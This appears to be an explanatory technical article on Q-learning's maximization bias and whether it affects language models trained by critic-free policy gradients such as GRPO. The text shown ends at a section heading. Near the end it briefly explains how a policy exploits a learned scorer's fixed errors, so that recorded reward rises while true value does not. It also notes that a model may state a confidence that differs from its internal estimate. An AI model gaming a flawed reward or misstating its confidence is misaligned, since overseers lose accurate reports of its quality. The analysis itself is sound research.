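# Whether the maximization bias of Q-learning carries over to language-model agents trained by policy gradients

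## How Q-learning comes to overestimate its actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, is one of the field's oldest methods. The agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as results come in. The estimates tend to be too high because one step in the calculation takes the largest of several uncertain estimates and treats it as the true value of the best action. Researchers call this error the maximization bias.

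Language models now also work as agents on tasks with many steps. Developers train most of them by policy gradients, which don't select the highest of several noisy value estimates as Q-learning does, so the bias does not carry over automatically. It could still arise wherever another part of the system picks the highest of several noisy scores. The question matters because an agent that overestimates its prospects takes risks it should decline. Answering it requires knowing exactly what produces the bias in Q-learning, where the mathematics is short and measurements date back to 1993.

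### States, actions and values

Picture an agent on a street, outside a gaming arcade. It can walk on, which ends the episode with nothing won or lost, or it can go in. Inside stand ten machines. The agent plays one of them, once, and the episode ends. Every machine loses ten cents per play on average, with a standard deviation of one dollar, so a single play can easily come out well ahead. The agent knows none of this at the start. (The set-up adapts a standard textbook illustration of the bias.)

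The street and the arcade are *states*. Walking on, going in and playing machine 7 are *actions*. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects from a given point to the end of the task. Many methods multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state.

The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a stated policy afterwards. Going in has an action value of −$0.10, whichever machines the policy favours. The *state value*, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go in, V is −$0.05 on the street. If it always walks on, V is zero, which is the highest value any policy can achieve there.

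The agent could learn what going in is worth by going in many times and averaging the payouts. Or it could go in, look up its current estimate of what the arcade is worth, and move its estimate for going in towards that number without waiting for a payout. The second method, *bootstrapping*, trains a value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate. It greatly reduces the experience needed in long tasks, but it also passes errors from one estimate to another.

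Q-learning bootstraps. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. The expression r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) is the target. The max has a good reason to be there: Q-learning aims at the value of acting as well as possible from s′ onwards, and if the estimates were exact, the highest of them would be just that value.

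But the estimates are not exact. Suppose the agent has played each machine once and recorded the payout as its estimate. The best machine is truly worth −$0.10. If payouts follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten records averages +$1.44, and this figure goes into the target for going in. Walking on is worth $0, so the agent goes in. More play shrinks the errors, though slowly. With every machine played equally often, the highest of the ten averages stays above zero in expectation until each machine has had about 237 plays. (A real Q-learner would keep returning to whichever machine looked best, and would find that one out sooner.)

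### Why the highest estimate is too high

The argument takes three lines. Write Q̂(a) for the estimate of action a and q(a) for its true value, and suppose every estimate is unbiased, so that E[Q̂(a)] = q(a). Let b be the action that is truly best. Whatever the noise does, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for b:

max_a Q̂(a) ≥ Q̂(b)

Averaging both sides over the noise gives

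E[max_a Q̂(a)] ≥ E[Q̂(b)] = q(b) = max_a E[Q̂(a)]

The two ends are equal only if no other action's estimate ever exceeds that of b; otherwise, the left side is strictly larger. Each individual estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate is high partly because of the action's true value and partly because of chance error, and the max includes both.

In the simplest case, all actions have a true value of 0 and the errors in their estimates are independent. The average of the highest estimate then equals the bias. The table shows the size of this bias for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and for uniform errors between −1 and 1.

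| Number of actions | Normal errors | Uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

The columns differ partly because the uniform errors have a smaller standard deviation, 0.58. With normal errors, the maximum overshoots by about one standard deviation for four actions and about 1.75 for sixteen.

The bias soon grows more slowly as actions are added. For M equally good actions whose estimates have normal errors with standard deviation σ, it is at most σ√(2 ln M). *QSIM* (2026) applies this bound to teams of agents that choose jointly, where M grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the bound is still only 4.8 standard deviations because it rises with the square root of the number of agents.

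The uniform column comes from the first analysis of the problem, by Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their concern was function approximation, the use of a neural network or similar model in place of a table with one entry per state and action. A model of this kind generalizes, and in generalizing it gets individual values slightly wrong. If the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, and all m actions in the next state are equally good, a single Q-learning target is too high by

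γε(m−1)/(m+1)

on average. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99 this comes to 0.33 for two actions, 0.66 for five and 0.90 for twenty. It can never pass γε, since no single error exceeds ε.

The bias is largest when all actions have the same true value. When the best action's error interval does not overlap with the next-best action's, the max always picks the right action and the bias vanishes. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to be a problem in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and much less of one in board games, where a position usually offers few good moves.

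Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that estimation errors can cause overestimation even when they are neither independent nor random. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have mean square C. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m−1)), which is about 0.58 for four actions and C = 1. The bound holds for every such set of estimates, not just on average, whether the errors come from luck in the rewards, a model that is too rigid, or a policy that has changed since the agent gathered its data. Some inaccuracy is unavoidable while an agent is still learning, so one should expect at least some bias in any Q-learner with several actions of nearly equal value.

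### How the error travels backwards

Bootstrapping carries the overestimate from one update into others. The inflated value of s′ enters the estimate for s, which enters the estimate for the state before s. Each step also takes a new maximum over estimates with their own errors, which can add to the overestimation.

The overestimate grows quickly as it passes back along a path, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every state has four equally good actions with true values of zero, the estimates have fresh normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.95. The largest of the four estimates is then too high by about 1.03 on average. This makes the target too high by 0.98 one step back from the end, 1.91 two steps back and 2.79 three steps back, approaching a limit of γ × 1.03/(1−γ), or about 19.6. The calculation assumes that the errors never shrink. When the values are stored in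 a table, the errors do shrink with enough data, and Q-learning provably converges to the true values in the limit, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls in a suitable way. This guarantee does not extend to Q-learning with a neural network.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out when accumulated overestimates make the policy fail. In their setting, the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal. The correct values fall with distance from the goal (1 for the last action, then γ, then γ²), so the agent reaches it by moving towards higher values. If each update adds an overestimate of γc, where c = ε(m−1)/(m+1) for m actions, the value one step before the last action becomes γ(1+c). If that exceeds 1, values rise with distance from the goal, and following them no longer leads the agent there. In this worst case, Q-learning should fail whenever γ is larger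 than 1/(1+c). For five actions and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.9375, which is below the discount factors common in practice.

They also considered a milder case, where the agent has learned every value on the path correctly except the first. Even with the most favourable γ, a path of ten steps with five actions per state tolerates errors of at most 0.065. For sixty steps, the limit is 0.0094, less than one percent of the reward at stake.

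Thrun and Schwartz's experiments used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot had five actions and received a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a collision. With the best of six function approximators, learning failed completely at a discount factor γ of 0.98. With one of the poorer approximators, a network with a linear output, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in the task could be higher than 1. Among other remedies, Thrun and Schwartz suggested mixing observed rewards into the targets, since observed rewards contain no inflated estimates.

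Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, splits the error of Q-learning into its positive and negative parts and derives a guaranteed rate of decay for each. The guaranteed rate can be slower for positive errors, because the max selects them and passes them on. This is a difference between two upper bounds, so positive errors need not decay more slowly in every run. On the textbook version of the arcade problem, the positive error stayed larger for longer when averaged over ten runs.

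### Roulette and the second estimate

The best-known demonstration uses a table of values and needs no neural network. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) applied Q-learning to roulette. The agent had 171 actions: 170 ways to bet $1, and one to walk away with $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After each bet, the agent faces the same choice again. The discount factor γ was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 values at once.

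After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates, the learned values of the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate of 1/n^0.8, which falls more slowly, they were between $9.58 and $9.64. Walking away was still worth $0, so an agent that acts on these values would never stop betting.

The values fall within a narrow range because they share the same source of error. A bet on a single number pays $36 about once in 38 spins, so early in training at least one bet always has an unusually high average return by luck. Every bet leads back to the same state, so the value of that one lucky bet enters the target for all 170. The slower-falling learning rate helps because it reduces the influence of early targets sooner.

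Van Hasselt's remedy separates two jobs that the max does at once: choosing an action and saying what it is worth. *Double Q-learning* keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and a coin toss decides which one to update. When it is Q_A's turn, the target is

r + γ Q_B(s′, a°), where a° is the action with the highest Q_A(s′,a)

Double Q-learning updates its two tables, Q_A and Q_B, from different experiences. Lucky outcomes that raise an action to the top of Q_A therefore don't inflate Q_B's estimate of that action's value. In the roulette experiment, the values converged far more quickly than with Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation.

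The double estimator, however, can underestimate the maximum. It gives an unbiased estimate of the value of the action it selects, but that action is sometimes the wrong one. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and −1, and their estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 1. The worse action gets the higher estimate 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages −0.24, when the correct value is 0. The ordinary maximum averages +0.20, which is slightly closer. Van Hasselt proved that, on average, the double estimator never exceeds the true maximum and falls below it whenever there is some chance of selecting an inferior action. If all actions are equally good, its average is exactly right, which is why it did so well at roulette.

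The second table also does not make the values more accurate in the long run. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2020) compares Q-learning and Double Q-learning close to convergence, assuming the task has a single optimal policy. If Double Q-learning uses twice the learning rate and reports the average of its two estimates, its mean-squared error equals that of Q-learning. Either estimate alone is no better than Q-learning's, and may be worse. Close to convergence, the max already selects the right action, so the case for a second estimate depends on its effect before that point, or in systems that never reach it.

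### Deep networks

In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image using Q-learning. Van Hasselt and his colleagues considered it close to a best case for the method, because the network was flexible and the games were deterministic, so random rewards could not distort its estimates. They ran the trained agent and compared its value estimates with the returns it actually received. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, sometimes by a wide margin.

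The fix, Double DQN, changes DQN as little as possible. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, to compute its targets. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the action and the older copy to estimate that action's value. The median score over the 49 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped during training just as its value estimates rose sharply, while learning was much more stable with Double DQN. These results are good evidence that the overestimates hurt performance, because the two programs differed only in how they computed the target.

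But the second network in Double DQN is an older copy of the first, so their estimates are far from independent and much of the bias remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN overestimates in all of 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge. They instead trained two value functions, each on targets computed with the other's value estimates. In the main version of their method, the two functions share every layer of one network except the last. This version reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, outperformed Double DQN in 47, and raised the average of the middle half of the scores by 31%.

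This version still overestimated less than Double DQN when Nagarajan and colleagues doubled its number of updates on eleven games, though its scores fell. They ran this test because the version normally makes half as many updates, so it might have overestimated less only because it learned more slowly and its errors had less time to compound.

They also varied how much the two value functions share. As the theory predicts, the estimates were lower when the functions shared less. Two fully separate networks often underestimated action values, and giving each its own store of training data lowered the estimates further. Lower estimates did not consistently bring better play. The fully separate networks beat Double DQN by 23%, while the version that shares most of its layers beat it by 31%, and the combination of separate networks and separate data played poorly on the eleven games.

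Researchers are still proposing new methods to address the problem. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), which concerns tasks with very many actions, lists several. Averaged Q-learning and Maxmin Q-learning both use multiple value functions, and their estimation bias shrinks as the number of functions grows. Doubly Bounded Q-learning adds a second estimator to counter the *under*estimation of Double Q-learning.

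### Inflated values and bad choices

Overestimates can be harmless. If the estimates for all actions in a state are too high by the same amount, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate makes the same choice it would have made without the error. For example, DQN played Pong optimally even though it slightly overestimated the value of its position.

Overestimation does harm when it is uneven across actions, and overestimation that is even in one state easily becomes uneven in the state before. If the estimate for every machine in the arcade rises by a dollar, the choice among the machines does not change. But the estimate for going in also rises by a dollar, while the estimate for walking on stays at zero, so the agent now makes the wrong choice at the door. Similarly, in the roulette result, the estimates for the 170 bets were inflated to within four cents of one another,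 while the estimate for the one exit was not inflated. An option that ends the episode, or whose outcome is certain, has no later maximum to raise its estimate. The bias therefore tilts an agent towards continuing and towards uncertain branches, which is the kind of error that would matter most in an agent deciding whether to stop, ask or decline.

The size of the error in an agent's value estimates is a poor predictor of how much it harms the policy. Van Hasselt's second experiment used a small grid in which each step before the goal earned −12 or +10 at random and the goal gave +5. After 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning's estimate for the starting state was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the true value of about 0.36, but its policy was much better. In some Atari games, however, Double DQN scored lower than DQN. In Centipede, the score fell from 63% of the human level with DQN to 21%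 with Double DQN. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or hurt, depending on the situation. Anyone who attributes an agent's bad decisions to this bias has to show both that its values are inflated and that the inflation changes how it ranks its options.

The maximization bias differs from the useful optimism built into many learning methods. Those methods deliberately add a bonus to the value of actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it will try them, and the bonus fades as experience accumulates. The maximization bias follows no such schedule. Van Hasselt pointed out that the estimated values of the roulette bets were still near $10 or higher after each bet had been updated 100,000 times, far above any reasonable optimistic estimate.

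Acting on an inflated value partly corrects it, because the agent then tries the overrated action and receives its actual reward. Van Hasselt noted that his grid experiment favoured Q-learning for this reason. A system that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such correction.

### The same error in a single choice

The inequality holds even without learning or a sequence of steps. For example, it applies to a firm that compares four projects on paper and picks the one with the best forecast. Auction theorists had long known a version of it as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates an oil field tends to win it. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general form the "optimizer's curse". *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the opening examples from their paper, together with a short proof.

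Smith and Winkler measured the expected disappointment, the gap between the estimate of the chosen option and that option's true value. The bias in a Q-learning target differs slightly because it compares the estimate with the true value of the best option. The disappointment is at least as large as this bias, since the chosen option is at most as good as the best one, and the two are equal when all options are equally good. For three equally good options, the disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations.

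The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces figures that a simulation error had made too low. In one example, three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. At Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). At Δ = 2, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21.

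Errors shared equally by all the options don't cause maximization bias. Smith and Winkler imagined two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always coincide, the bias is zero, because the two estimates are always equal and choosing between them can't favor the one that is too high. A scorer that overrates every option equally therefore has a different fault, which needs a different remedy.

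Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker treats each estimate as a noisy measurement, combines it with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth, and ranks the options by the results. This moves extreme estimates towards the prior expectation, and if the prior is correct, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the decision maker would get the probability distributions in practice.

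### Four conditions to check

Q-learning writes overestimated values back into its own estimates and then maximizes over those estimates again, whereas a firm that picks one overestimated project is disappointed only once. Whether another system has the same problem therefore depends on four conditions, each of which can fail independently.

1. **The value estimates are noisy.** Their errors must also differ from option to option, since a shared error cancels out of the comparison. An exact score leaves no luck to select.
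2. **Something takes a maximum over them.** This can be a written max, a ranking that keeps the top entry, or a training process that pushes a policy towards whatever a learned critic scores highly, as in some actor-critic methods. Averaging over the options introduces no upward bias.
3. **The same estimate both chooses and values.** If independent evidence sets the value after the choice, the upward error goes away, and a smaller value than the true maximum may take its place. An older copy of the same network is only partly independent.
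4. **The result feeds back into learning.** The first three conditions suffice for the winner's curse, for instance when a system samples several answers and reports the top score as its expected quality. Compounding requires that the inflated value also become a target, or otherwise shape the estimates over which the next maximum runs.

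## Why policy gradients without a critic avoid the bias

An agent trained by policy gradient samples an action, observes the reward, and becomes more or less likely to repeat that action. The simplest versions have no critic (a learned model that estimates values during training), so they have no stored value estimates that taking a maximum could inflate. Developers of open-weight language models now mostly use these versions. The argument that they avoid the maximization bias depends on assumptions about the reward that don't always hold.

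### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities, so the model is already a policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete, when the model receives a single score, say 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The discount factor γ is commonly 1, so the return from any token onwards equals the final score.

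One can also treat the whole answer as a single action, as Choi, Ahn and colleagues do in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026). The prompt x is then the only state, and the answer y earns the reward R(x,y). The two descriptions agree because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_t−1)

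When an agent uses tools, search results and error messages enter the text between the model's own tokens, and the model did not choose them. The derivation below still works for such an agent, and the formula will make the reason clear.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Training should raise the expected reward, which depends on the model's weights θ:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(x,y)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. The score of a given answer does not depend on θ, only the answer's probability does, so

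∇J = Σ_y R(x,y) ∇π_θ(y|x)

This is correct but useless as it stands, because the sum runs over every answer the model could possibly write. An average over the model's own answers would be far more convenient, since a handful of samples can estimate an average. The derivative of a logarithm supplies one. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, one can replace ∇π with π ∇log π:

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[ R(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

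REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples an answer, scores it, and multiplies the score by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The product is an unbiased estimate of ∇J.

For an agent with tools, the probability of a whole episode also includes factors for the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns these factors into separate terms in a sum, and their gradient is zero because they don't depend on the model's weights. The developer can therefore estimate the policy gradient without modeling the search engine or the test suite.

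Textbooks often state the same result with the action value Q(s,a) in place of the reward. The true Q is unknown, so REINFORCE uses the observed return instead. This does not bias the gradient estimate, because an action's value is the expected return after taking it.

### Subtracting a baseline

REINFORCE in this bare form is very noisy. Suppose a model gives answers A and B with probability one half each, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. Answer A earns a reward of 101 and B earns 100. The correct gradient is 0.25, a mild push towards A. But the estimate from one sample is +50.5 if the model gives A and −50 if it gives B, so each estimate is far from the correct gradient even though they average to it.

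Subtracting a baseline b from the reward fixes this. With b = 100.5, the estimate is 0.25 whichever answer the policy samples. The difference R − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the answer did than the policy's average answer.

Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the sampled answer:

E[ b ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

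The probabilities of all answers sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change of weights can make every answer more likely at once. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

The proof doesn't require b to be accurate, so it holds even when b is an overestimate. With a baseline of 200 in the example, nearly double what either answer earns, the estimates become −49.5 for A and +50 for B, and their average is still 0.25. An inflated baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction, whereas in Q-learning an inflated estimate goes directly into the next target.

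The baseline b must not depend on the sampled answer. If it were that answer's own reward, for example, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues predict the baseline with a *probe*, a small linear model that takes the language model's internal activations as input. The probe's predictions are better when its input includes activations from the answer itself, but using such a prediction directly as that answer's baseline would bias the gradient. They therefore sample two answers to each prompt and compute the baseline for each one from the other.

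### Baselines from other answers to the same prompt

The most common critic-free methods get their baseline by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing the rewards. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the advantage of answer i among k answers is

A_i = R_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_j≠i R_j

The first term is the answer's own reward. The second is the average reward of the other answers, which estimates how well the current policy does on this prompt. The sampler draws the answers independently, so the baseline for answer i does not depend on answer i, and the proof above applies exactly.

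Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_k)) / std(R_1, …, R_k)

The numerator compares the answer's reward with the group average, and the denominator rescales the result by the spread of the group's rewards. This rescaling has side effects, which the next section covers. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

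The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it fails the independence condition on paper. The violation turns out to be benign. A line of algebra shows that

R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_k) = ((k−1)/k) × (the RLOO advantage of answer i)

so using the group mean shrinks every advantage by the same fixed factor, 7/8 for a group of eight. A slightly larger learning rate would undo it. For a group of four with one correct answer, the numbers are as follows.

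| | Reward | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If all the answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

GRPO training usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio so that no single batch can move the policy too far. Because of the clipping, the later steps are not exactly unbiased. Clipping does not introduce a maximum over values, because the min in the GRPO objective only compares the clipped and unclipped versions of the same term for the same token.

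Developers dropped the critic for practical reasons, not to escape overestimation. Yang and colleagues give two. First, a language model can restart from any prompt as many times as needed, so sampling more answers can replace a learned estimate of the average answer's quality. Second, the critic is typically another full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed for training. ReMax, an early critic-free method, matched the results of PPO, the standard policy-gradient method with a critic, while using half the memory and training twice as fast.

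Without a critic, gradient estimates are noisier. If the total number of answers is fixed, sampling more answers per prompt gives a better baseline but covers fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues proved that, for a given baseline, the variance of the gradient is lowest with one answer per prompt. They also tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, computing the baselines in advance so that only the split between prompts and answers differed. Eight answers per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients than one answer to each of eight times as many prompts. This noise can slow training or make it unstable, but it does not systematically push the gradient in one direction.

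### The four conditions

Critic-free policy gradients clearly meet the noise condition, one of the four conditions for a compounding maximization bias. A model may guess the right answer by luck, or fail because a tool timed out. Still, each return measures what the policy actually earned, and over repeated tries the returns average to the true action value.

A policy gradient without a critic takes no maximum over these measurements. Q-learning needs the max because it estimates the value of the best possible behaviour, whereas a policy gradient depends only on what the current policy does. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with Cliff Walking, a textbook task in which the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning settles on that path because its max leaves out the risk of a stray exploratory step. SARSA, a close relative that replaces the max with the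 action the agent actually took, learns a longer and safer route. SARSA still bootstraps, unlike REINFORCE, but both learn from what the agent actually does, including its missteps.

Policy gradients without a critic also avoid using the same evidence to choose an action and to value it. The policy samples each answer before it is scored, so random error in the score can't affect which answer is sampled. In Q-learning, the max chooses an action using estimates that already contain errors. Random error in the scores does affect the next version of the policy, but that version's answers are newly sampled and scored. This protection depends on fresh data, and Yang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning for language models is almost entirely on-policy. A system that keeps its highest-scoring answers and trains on them again loses part of this protection, because it uses the same scores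 to select the answers and to train on them.

The remaining issue is feedback, where one estimate becomes the target for another. RLOO and GRPO avoid this because their baselines are averages of rewards observed in the current batch, and the algorithm discards them after using them for that batch. Even a large error in a baseline therefore can't spread to the previous step.

### Four equally good actions again

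In the earlier example, four actions were each worth zero, their estimates had normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate was 1.03 too high on average. Suppose a policy chooses each of these actions with a probability of 1/4, and a batch happens to contain each one once, with returns of +1.2, −0.3, +0.4 and −0.9.

A Q-learner that stores these numbers as its estimates will report that the state is worth 1.2. The average return of the batch is 0.1. The RLOO advantages are 1.47, −0.53, 0.40 and −1.33, so this particular batch does make the first action more likely, although that action is no better than the others. But the next batch brings new luck, which favours each action equally often. In expectation,

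E[ R ∇log π(a) ] = E[ E[R|a] ∇log π(a) ] = 0

because E[R|a], the true value of the action, is zero for all four. (If all four were worth 5, the result would still be zero, by the baseline argument.) The average return of a batch is likewise an unbiased estimate of the state value: it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer who looks back over a training run and quotes its best batch brings the winner's curse back in, but the algorithm itself doesn't do this.

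The gap widens over many steps. In the earlier calculation, a discount factor below 1 capped the Q-learner's overestimate. With γ = 1, as is usual for language models, the overestimate grows by 1.03 per step without limit and reaches 103 after a hundred steps. An observed return over a hundred steps, each with independent reward noise of standard deviation 1, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A real vocabulary also offers far more than four choices. For 150,000 equally good tokens, the bound σ√(2 ln M) is about 4.9 standard deviations per step. Few situations offer that many equally good tokens, and a trained Q-learner's errors would shrink with data, but plain Q-learning over tokens would start with large overestimates.

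In the arcade example, consider a policy that goes in half the time and picks a machine at random. Its expected gradient with respect to the log-odds of going in is ¼ × (−$0.10 − $0) = −0.025, a small push towards walking on from the first batch. A single batch can still push the policy the wrong way. With fifty visits, fifty refusals and normally distributed payouts, the visits show an average profit about 24% of the time, which pushes the policy towards going in. But there is no longer a systematic tilt towards options that lead to further choices.

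### What current models are trained with

Yang and colleagues sorted the literature on reinforcement learning for language models by design choice. They call critic-free policy gradients "the practical default, not the only option", and find that nearly all methods learn from complete returns without bootstrapping. In the rest of reinforcement learning, by contrast, methods that learn values dominate. There are versions of Q-learning for language models, such as ILQL and ShiQ, but only a limited number of papers use them.

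Technical reports on open-weight models are better evidence of what developers run at scale than a survey of papers, which measures research effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics and coding, each by supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The 2025 reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 also name GRPO.

DeepSeek then merged its specialists by a different method, on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the previous model. The final model, the student, writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of more than ten specialist teachers. The loss is a weighted sum of divergences between the student's distribution and each teacher's:

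L(θ) = Σ_i w_i D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_E_i)

where π_E_i is teacher i and w_i its weight. So the last stage that shaped the released model was not a policy gradient on task reward. It doesn't reopen the door to maximization bias either. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary, so the target at each token is a known probability distribution, and nothing selects the highest of several noisy values. Whatever faults the teachers have, the student can of course inherit.

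Moonshot AI's models seem to follow a similar plan. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning in post-training, and third-party research notes on *Kimi K3* describe supervised fine-tuning, then nine expert models trained by reinforcement learning, then distillation from all of them. As for the algorithm, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a squared loss that it labels "Kimi", though the label alone doesn't establish that K3 used it. For an answer y sampled from the policy π_t at the start of a training round, the loss is

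( (1/η) log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − R(x,y) + b(x) )²

The loss reaches zero when the answer's log-probability has risen by η times the difference between its reward and the baseline. Although this resembles regression, minimizing the loss begins with a REINFORCE step. At the start of the round, π equals π_t, so the logarithm is zero and the gradient of the expected loss is exactly −2/η times the policy gradient with baseline b. Later in the round, the updates differ from REINFORCE, and a poor baseline can shift the result, which it could not do in REINFORCE. The loss still uses observed rewards, with no estimated value of a later state.

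Both companies have since released newer models, and their training methods may have changed. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covers DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

It is harder to tell whether closed models are trained with a critic. OpenAI described using PPO, including a critic, for InstructGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 4 among the models that owe their reasoning to reinforcement learning, but the list doesn't give their algorithms, which could use a critic, omit one, or mix the two approaches. This section's argument applies to the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models only if OpenAI, Anthropic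 and Google train them without a critic, which can't be assumed just because DeepSeek does so.

### What an unbiased gradient leaves open

This argument concerns only the gradient of the reward the developer uses. If that reward is wrong, the gradient estimate is still unbiased, but following it optimizes the policy for the wrong objective.

In the four-action example, each sample had a new error, so the errors cancelled on average. Suppose instead that a learned model scores the actions and its errors are fixed, so that it overrates the first action by 1.2 every time. More sampling no longer removes the error. The expected gradient now favours the first action, and training continues until the policy picks it almost always. The recorded reward climbs to 1.2 while the true value stays at zero. Averaged over many such scorers, the final reward overstates the true value by 1.03, the same as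 the maximum in Q-learning. Although the algorithm contains no explicit max, training as a whole takes a maximum over the scorer's fixed errors.

How much this matters depends on where the reward comes from. A program that runs unit tests or compares a number with the known solution leaves little room for such errors, though tests can still miss bugs. For the many tasks without such a check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a generative reward model, in which the language model itself judges answers against written criteria. DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together, which according to the report makes the scoring highly robust. But the scores are still estimates, and the model that grades the answers shares its weights with the model that produces them.

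"Unbiased" also describes only the average of the gradient estimate over many possible batches, not whether the trained model's confidence is accurate. If the reward depends only on correctness, it is the same for a right answer whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence, so it doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence accurately.

The models do seem to contain information about those chances. Choi and colleagues tested their probe on four models, with tasks in mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. From the models' internal activations, it predicted the average score on new prompts about as well as a separately trained critic of the same size as the language model, and often better. They fitted the probe to rewards that other answers to the same prompt had earned, so its training involved no maximum. However, the probe is separate from the model. Even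 when a model's activations contain a decent estimate of its prospects, the model can still state a different one, or attempt a task for which the estimate is too low to justify trying.

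## How policy gradients can still favour luck and overconfidence

In expectation, a policy gradient without a critic takes no maximum over noisy values. In practice, however, GRPO rescales its advantages, and every method learns from small batches, in which a mediocre answer can look good by luck. Either can make a model overconfident or too likely to repeat an early success. The result resembles maximization bias but has different causes and remedies.

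### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

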